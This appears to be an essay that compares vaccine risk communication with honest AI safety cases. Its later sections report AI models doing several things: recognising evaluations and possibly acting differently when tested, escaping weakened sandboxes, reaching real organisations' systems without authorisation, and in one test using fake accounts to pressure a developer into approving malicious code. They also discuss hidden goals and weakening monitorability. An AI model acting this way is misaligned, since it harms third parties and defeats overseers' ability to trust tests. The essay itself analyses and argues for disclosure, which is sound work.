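| Study | What the open message added | Effect on willingness to be vaccinated | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues | The vaccine's drawbacks | Lower | Higher than with vague reassurance |
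| Kerr and colleagues, first study | Full trial results | No detectable change | No comparison with people who read nothing |
| Wegwarth and colleagues | Harms, and absolute risks | Not tested | No detectable difference |
| Batteux and colleagues | A range and reasons for doubt | None at first, then a smaller loss after bad news | None at first, then a smaller loss after bad news |
| Stedtnitz and colleagues | A range | None at first, then some protection after bad news | Not tested |

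The effects on willingness to be vaccinated are easier to reconcile, because disclosure reduces acceptance most when a product has the most drawbacks to reveal. Petersen's participants learned that a vaccine was worse than they might have hoped, while Kerr's read about one that prevented more than 90% of cases.

The results on trust may differ because the studies compared openness with different alternatives. Petersen and colleagues compared it with vagueness, and a reader can see at once that "acceptable side effects" is evasive. The confident announcement in Batteux's experiment and the one-sided message in Wegwarth's both gave a number, so neither looked evasive. People may trust an open message more than an evasive one immediately, but recognise false confidence only after the claim proves wrong. This explanation still needs a test, because no single experiment has compared open, vague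 and overconfident messages both before and after bad news.

### Ranges, disagreement and ignorance

An official can be uncertain because her data support only a range of estimates, because experts disagree, or because nobody has studied the question. People react differently to each kind of uncertainty, and their reactions also depend on how she words it.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read the range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence admitting that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Combining four online experiments gave these effects, in standard deviations:

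| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A small loss of trust in the number is appropriate, since a figure with a margin of error is less reliable than one without. Officials fear a loss of trust in the source, but numerical ranges caused almost none. The fifth experiment added a range to the unemployment rate in a real BBC News website article and found no effect on trust in either the number or the statisticians. Describing uncertainty in words may reduce trust more, partly because words give less information. A reader told that a figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" cannot tell whether it might be wrong by 1% or by half.

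Participants were less sensitive to how much uncertainty there was. Halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain they thought the number was, and simply calling a figure "estimated" did not make it seem less certain. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for a similar problem in trust in machines, where large differences in what a machine can do produce only small differences in trust. A wide range should reduce confidence more than a narrow one, so a communicator may need to explain whether a range is wide for that kind of figure.

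Disagreement among experts harms trust more than admitting the limits of the data. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite reviews of earlier research in which people reacted most negatively when experts contradicted each other, and often did not react badly when the uncertainty came from limits in the data. Those reviews compare studies with different topics and wording, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the kind of uncertainty. Still, it is reasonable for people to react differently, because experts who give a range agree on what the data can show, while a dispute means that at least some of the experts are wrong. This also explains why accurately reporting that most doctors agree, as in the Czech example, can be so useful.

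Admitting ignorance can also reduce trust. Batteux and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on an imaginary pandemic, in which statements such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be" lowered both trust and willingness to be vaccinated. Officials who know that little must say so to be honest, but those who can give a range of estimates lose trust needlessly if they say only that they are unsure.

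Officials can also claim more uncertainty than exists. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a web page that clearly denied any link between vaccines and autism with one that said a link could not be ruled out. Böhm, Schneider and colleagues tested both versions on nearly 3,000 American adults (*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, 2026). Those who read the new version considered vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less.

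The new wording misleads people even though no study can rule out a link of every size. Readers assume a health agency mentions a doubt because it has evidence for it, so they treat a statement that would apply to any vaccine as a warning about this one. An honest version would state how large an effect the existing studies could have missed. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) says that the findings are not an argument against openness and that authorities should communicate uncertainty in proportion to the evidence. The experiment is also evidence against any simple rule that admitting doubt earns trust.

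### The vaccine pauses of 2021

On 13 April 2021, American authorities recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine while they investigated six cases of a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, so fewer than one in a million were known to have had the clot. The authorities lifted the pause after ten days. Many people feared that the pause would discourage all kinds of vaccination.

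Before-and-after surveys mostly found that pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine did not turn people against vaccination. From 17 to 19 April 2021, researchers surveyed again 1,143 unvaccinated people they had questioned before the pause. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that their attitudes were stable, with a modest shift in favour of vaccination. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* later found that a fair number of people who had been hesitant in early April were vaccinated by the end of the month.

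Interviewing the same people twice avoids mistaking a change in who is being surveyed for a change in opinion. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, which used two large surveys, found that the hesitant share of unvaccinated Americans was rising before and during the pause and then levelled off. But that share rises whenever willing people get vaccinated. If 40 of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant and 20 of the willing ones get vaccinated, the hesitant share rises from 40% to 50% although nobody has changed their mind.

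Demand for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell sharply. In SurveyMonkey's polling, among women aged 18 to 48 who were willing to be vaccinated, the share who would take it dropped from 46% in the week before the pause to 17% in the week the pause began. Over the same period, the Axios-Ipsos index found no change in general vaccine hesitancy, so people distinguished well between vaccines. Their reactions matched individual risk less closely, because willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell about as much among men and older people as among younger women, who had the highest risk of clots.

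Confidence in other vaccines may have survived because the pause was also evidence that the monitoring system worked. Officials who stopped one vaccine over six cases among millions of people would probably have noticed a similar problem with the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which far more Americans had received. The pause was also cautious and open. Eiser and White found both qualities in false alarms that raised trust, although the alarm in this case was real.

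The pause affected distrustful people differently. In a housing survey reported in *Stemming the tide of distrust*, 23% of unvaccinated respondents said the pause had strongly influenced them, and this group had much less faith that Covid vaccines worked. The two large surveys likewise found that people discouraged by the pause were less inclined to take any vaccine, and that reactions depended on trust in the health authorities. Some of these people may have cited the pause to justify a decision they had already made.

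The effect on the number of people vaccinated is less certain. *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* estimates how the American rollout would have continued without the pause and concludes that the pause significantly reduced vaccinations. That conclusion depends on how fast vaccination would have slowed anyway. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* attributes the slowdown mainly to the country running out of people eager to be vaccinated. Absolutely Maybe, a blog that reviews the evidence on both pauses, adds that both vaccines had major supply problems at the time, so a fall in doses given doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people wanted them.

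European countries had faced the same choice a month earlier, when 17 of them suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over reports of blood clots. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy rose by four percentage points in the week after the suspension, and that the effect was mostly short-lived. *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, which analysed answers from more than 35,000 people in 28 countries, concluded that the controversy contributed relatively little to hesitancy, which had been growing since the rollout began. It also found that trust in the relevant institutions gradually declined. Because people heard about the clots and the suspensions at almost the same time, surveys can't easily separate their reaction to the danger from their reaction to the governments' response.

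No country could have kept the clots secret for long, so the realistic alternative to a pause was to keep vaccinating and issue a warning. That would have been just as open, and it might have saved more lives where Covid was spreading fast and other vaccines were scarce. The evidence from 2021 therefore supports disclosing a risk more strongly than it supports pausing a vaccine because of one.

### What officials owe people

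Some defenders of openness would want it even if it lowered both trust and acceptance. A vaccine exposes a healthy person to a small risk, and her consent means little if someone has hidden that risk from her. An official who plays down the risk makes part of the decision for her. The Communication Initiative's *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some people call for transparency to increase uptake or maintain trust, and others because they consider it an ethical imperative. If an experiment found that openness neither increased uptake nor maintained trust, only the ethical reason would still hold.

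Public health officials have a stronger argument for leaving out a tiny vaccine risk than that a lie can save lives. No announcement can include every fact, so they have to choose what to emphasise. A frightening one-in-a-million risk may dominate people's thinking more than a much larger risk from the disease, and stating it without context could leave them with a less accurate picture than omitting it would. People who catch the disease because others refused the vaccine didn't consent to that risk either. Van der Bles and colleagues quote researchers who argue that the push for transparency about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good".

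This reply is a good reason to put a risk in context. Officials can report the number of clots alongside the number of people vaccinated, compare the risk with the disease's risk for someone of the same age, and list the symptoms that mean a patient should see a doctor. This information makes people's beliefs more accurate. Hiding the risk misleads people and deprives the few who develop a clot of a warning that might get them treated in time.

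The risk to other people is harder to answer, because a person's right to decide for herself does not settle what she may do to her neighbours. But if refusing vaccination endangers others enough to justify overriding that choice, a government can require vaccination openly and defend the law in court and at elections. A government that hides the vaccine's risks also overrides people's choices, but in a way nobody can challenge.

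## Presenting an AI safety case honestly

An honest safety case leaves readers with roughly the trust they would have if they knew everything the developer knows. In 2025 Anthropic published what was, as far as it knew, the first document close to a full safety case for an AI model, and it has since published longer ones. These documents are unusually candid, but they rely partly on tests that the newest models often identify as possible tests.

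### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to release an AI assistant that reads and answers people's email. Its main worry is that the assistant will send private information to the wrong person. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States how safe the system is, and in what use | When it handles customers' email, the assistant leaks private information in fewer than 3 in 1,000 runs |
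| Evidence | Supplies the facts | It leaked nothing in 1,000 test runs |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | An assistant that leaked more often would very probably have done so at least once |
| Assumptions | State what must be true for the argument to work | The tests resemble customers' email, and the assistant behaves the same way in both |
| Voiding conditions | State what would make the claim lapse | The company changes the model, or lets it open customers' bank accounts |

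It is easy to leave out the argument because a test result seems to need no explanation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise one AI framework for supporting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone. Readers have to work out why the evidence is enough.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes defeaters that challenge a claim, its evidence or the inference between them. A series of real leaks would challenge the email company's claim directly. If the software that graded the tests had ignored attachments, the evidence would be in doubt. If the assistant could tell test messages from real ones, the inference would be in doubt, because the test results might be accurate but reveal little about how it treats customers.

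A developer can publish the defeaters it has not resolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in a worked example. One defeater it lists as open is that employees who keep using an AI agent may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, a problem it says more evidence or better arguments cannot solve. Publishing this defeater lets readers decide whether they can accept the risk.

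### From government sketches to company reports

Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that the first safety cases for advanced AI would rely on inability arguments, which hold that a model is too weak to do serious harm. Those arguments fail once models become strong enough, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, have sketched other arguments.

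In one sketch, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by faking results. The company trains the agent by making AI systems debate answers before a human judge, in a game designed so that honesty wins. The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play.
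2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small once the company starts using the agent.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One missing piece is a way to show that a model is not avoiding certain strategies during training to keep training from reinforcing them. A sketch like this cannot reassure anyone about a real product, but it identifies research that might help do so.

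Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as a practice run for such documents. They assessed whether the company's models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". They called the document a risk report because "safety case" might imply that the company had met a level of safety fixed in advance. Anthropic also published reviews by an internal team and by METR, which both endorsed the rating but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence.

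The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes three main claims: Anthropic's training is unlikely to give Claude Opus 4.6 dangerous goals, an assessment found none, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. The value of the second claim depends heavily on the third. Suppose investigators would miss unhidden dangerous goals 5% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that the model could hide its goals completely. A dangerous model would then pass the assessment 14.5% of the time. Better investigators could not bring that figure below 10% without more evidence about the model's ability to hide its goals.

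The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extends the argument to eight claims. A reader's guide, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, highlights the claim that models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight. Many of the other claims depend on this one, because they treat a lack of evidence of misbehaviour as evidence that there is no misbehaviour.

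Feakins and colleagues make a similar objection to AI safety cases in general, which is that developers call a system safe because they could not find faults in it at release. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and test flights without crashes are only part of the case. Without a record of such decisions, a safety case may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving whatever already exists, as happened with the Nimrod.

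Anthropic's documents partly meet this objection. The February report examines how training might have produced dangerous goals, and Bowman and colleagues report that work on the pilot led Anthropic to change its training so that models' reasoning would be easier to monitor.

### How far people trust AI

As with robotaxis, acceptance of AI is a poor measure of trust, because many people use it without trusting it. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these people, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed before the release of ChatGPT, trust had fallen while use had grown.

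Americans have also become more worried about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Concern doesn't necessarily mean distrust, since someone may trust a chatbot's answers and still worry about her job. Both surveys predate the AI incidents of summer 2026, so they cannot show whether those incidents changed anyone's mind.

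The most relevant experiments on how safety information changes trust in AI tested certification labels, most of which raised trust. But a label contains only good news, whereas an honest safety case also includes the system's weaknesses. The vaccine experiments are a better guide to how people react to disclosed weaknesses, although they tested messages much shorter than a safety case.

### A thousand tests without a failure

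The email assistant leaked nothing in 1,000 tests. By the zero-failure bound, its leak rate is below about 0.3% per run, with 95% confidence. If customers run it a million times a day, there could still be up to 3,000 leaks a day:

1,000,000 × 0.003 = 3,000

The company could report the same result in three ways.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Misleading | "Our assistant passed all 1,000 of its privacy tests." |
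| Accurate but unreadable | "Zero events in n = 1,000 independent trials; one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the per-run event probability 0.299%, conditional on exchangeability with the deployment distribution." |
| Accurate and clear | "Our assistant leaked no private information in 1,000 tests. That is too few tests to rule out rare leaks. The true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, and because customers use the assistant about a million times a day, that would mean up to 3,000 leaks a day. There may be far fewer, or none. We tested ordinary office email. We did not test what happens when someone tries to trick the assistant. These results apply only to the current version." |

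Every statement in the misleading version is true, but it suggests that leaks don't happen. An assistant that leaked once in 1,000 runs, and therefore about 1,000 times a day, would have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. One that leaked 10 times a day would have a 99% chance.

The unreadable version tells a customer almost nothing, though a statistician can get nearly everything she needs from it. It mainly protects the company, which can later say it disclosed the limit.

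A critic could also mislead people with the same figures by writing "AI assistant may leak 3,000 emails a day." That presents the worst case as a forecast, but the tests are just as consistent with no leaks at all. The clear version therefore includes both ends of the range.

The company could narrow the range faster by monitoring real use than by running more tests, because one day of use provides a thousand times as many runs as the tests did. That works only if the company can detect leaks, and it would learn about some of them after they had caused harm. It could release the assistant to a few thousand customers first and publish a new figure each week.

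The company should also check whether people understand the clear version. It could show each wording to a random third of a group of customers and ask how many leaks a day they think are possible. If it asked only how much they trusted the assistant, it would probably choose the misleading wording.

### Where cars, vaccines and reactors stop being a guide

A vaccine stays the same after a regulator approves it, but an AI company can release new models within weeks of each other. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. For its risk rating, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 refers to the August *Risk Report*, which covered the company's models as of 15 July.

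Carrying a rating over from an old model to a new one can be reasonable if the two are closely similar. In February, Anthropic wrote that its argument from experience "relies crucially" on three facts about the previous model: it was trained similarly, it was not dramatically less capable, and its use had produced no significant warning signs. These make good voiding conditions because the argument no longer holds if any of them stops being true. Robotaxi software also changes often, but a robotaxi company can at least compare each version's crashes on the same streets.

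The worst harms from AI also have no base rate, because no AI catastrophe has occurred. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can compare its cars with the known rate of road deaths in the United States. By the zero-failure bound, four years without an AI catastrophe since the release of ChatGPT would rule out only an annual chance above 53%, and the models of 2022 are poor evidence about those of 2026. A safety case for such harms therefore has to depend on reasoning about how they might happen. Readers should expect a developer to explain that reasoning and to admit that no count of past events supports it.

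People also use AI models for far more purposes than cars or vaccines. A robotaxi company chooses which streets its cars drive on, and a vaccine has a stated dose. Anthropic wrote in February that it knew less about how outsiders used its models than about how its own staff did. Nobody has a list of a model's future uses before release, so developers can't test a representative sample of them. A developer can narrow its safety claim, for example to office email in English, but customers may still use the model for other things.

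AI is easier to study than the older technologies in one respect. A developer can run an exact copy of a model through a million tests, or repeat an incident with one detail changed, which nobody could do with Chernobyl. AI safety cases could therefore become very strong on common failures but stay weak on catastrophic ones.

### When a model suspects a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen engineers had deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution only while a test was running. An AI model may learn to recognise tests even if nobody intends it to.

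In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the government's own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

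The 96% figure weakens the evidence from tests, but it does not mean that the model misbehaves when nobody is testing it. A model can consider the possibility of a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. As a worst case, suppose the email assistant suspected a test in 960 of its 1,000 runs and would never leak anything while suspicious. Only the other 40 runs would then be evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

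| Tests that still count | Highest leak rate left open (95% confidence) | Leaks a day in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 570 | 0.5% | About 5,000 |
| 40 | 7.2% | About 72,000 |

*The last two rows assume that the assistant never suspects a test in real use.*

The middle row corresponds to another figure for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% of Opus 5.5's. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. It could have made the model more careful, or merely made it mention the test in its answer.

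A developer could measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal a test, then publishing both results. If the model misbehaved equally often in both cases, readers could worry much less about the 96%.

An AISI security test of an earlier model, Mythos 5, showed the need for such a comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. If the cause was awareness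 of being tested, the improvement might not carry over to real use, as it probably would with better training.

Monitoring real use is the obvious alternative to relying on tests. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening too, some faster than the researchers had expected.

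The word "low" also needs context. Anthropic rated this kind of risk "very low" until the summer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic raised the rating because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A customer who read only the November rating could easily mistake "low" for good news, when it was worse than the February rating. Mowshowitz (2026), an outside critic, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk is still low, but he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. On biological risks, he asks what result would have crossed the next threshold. Readers need an answer, because a rating that would have been "low" whatever the tests found is no evidence of safety.

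### Would trust survive full knowledge?

A developer can check whether a safety case is honest by asking how a reader's trust would change if she knew everything the developer knows. If her trust would fall, the presentation is misleading, even if every sentence is true. If it would rise a great deal, the presentation is too pessimistic and may be putting people off a useful system. The developer does not have to publish everything, because most details would not change the reader's opinion.

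A demonstration misleads viewers when the developer hides that they picked it from several attempts. Suppose an AI agent completes a task 30% of the time. If the developer records ten attempts, they have a 97% chance of getting at least one success to publish. A viewer who learned about the other attempts would trust the agent less. The developer could state how many attempts they recorded and how they chose the one they show.

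Favourable benchmarks mislead people in the same way. If two equally good models compete on 20 benchmarks, each will win about ten, and both companies can advertise ten victories. The choice of what to count also matters. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Recent models reached outside it in a fifth to a third of cases. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in only 3.1% of scenarios. An advertiser would prefer the smaller number and a critic the larger one. A reader who had seen only one would probably change her mind on seeing the other, so an honest summary needs both, with a sentence on what each one counts.

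When evaluators are paid, readers need to be able to trust their work even after learning its terms, and payment is only one of those terms. METR (2026) discloses that its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 was unpaid, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed this review of the August report by METR staff, that Anthropic made no redactions, and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. These statements are reassuring about this review, but readers never see a review that a company has vetoed. A company could fix this by promising to announce every veto. It could also name any usual tester that it left out. Anthropic reportedly left out AISI before releasing Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026,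 *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

The clearest failure is to keep quiet about a known incident, as in Cruise's case. But a developer may also have nothing to disclose because it hasn't looked for incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

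The search had missed some records. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January and attributes it to an early version of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was the main subject of the February *Risk Report*, which Anthropic published without knowing about the incident. Readers in February would have wanted to know about it, even though it does not refute the report's conclusion, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access and a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems.

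Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. "We found four incidents in 481 million records" is much more informative than "we know of four incidents", because it shows how hard the company looked. A reader should therefore also ask whether she would keep her trust if she learned what the developer could easily find out.

### Misuse and silent rivals

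Some details, such as how someone got past a model's safeguards, would help other people misuse the model. Publishing test scenarios can also spoil them, because later models may train on the text and learn to recognise the tests.

A developer can usually disclose how serious a weakness is without explaining how to exploit it. It can also let someone independent read what the public cannot. Anthropic removed some text from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), but showed all of it to METR and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. A reader who trusts METR has some reason to think the missing text would not change her mind. This arrangement is weaker for commercial secrets, which Anthropic also removed, because withholding them mainly protects the company rather than protecting the public from misuse, and the company decides which secrets to keep.

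The second objection is that honesty may lose a company customers. If one company admits to four incidents and its rivals admit to none, customers may conclude that the rivals are safer, when the rivals may only have searched less. The labelling experiments suggest that few customers would treat a lack of reported incidents as a warning. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues knew of no comparable document from any other leading AI developer.

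One company's disclosure can also prompt others. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published an embarrassing incident, and it then urged other AI companies to do the same. But companies have less reason to follow when they have more to hide, so a legal duty would be more reliable. California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but the incident reports go to the state, not the public. If a law also required every developer to publish how many records it had searched and how many incidents it had found, customers could compare a candid company with its rivals.
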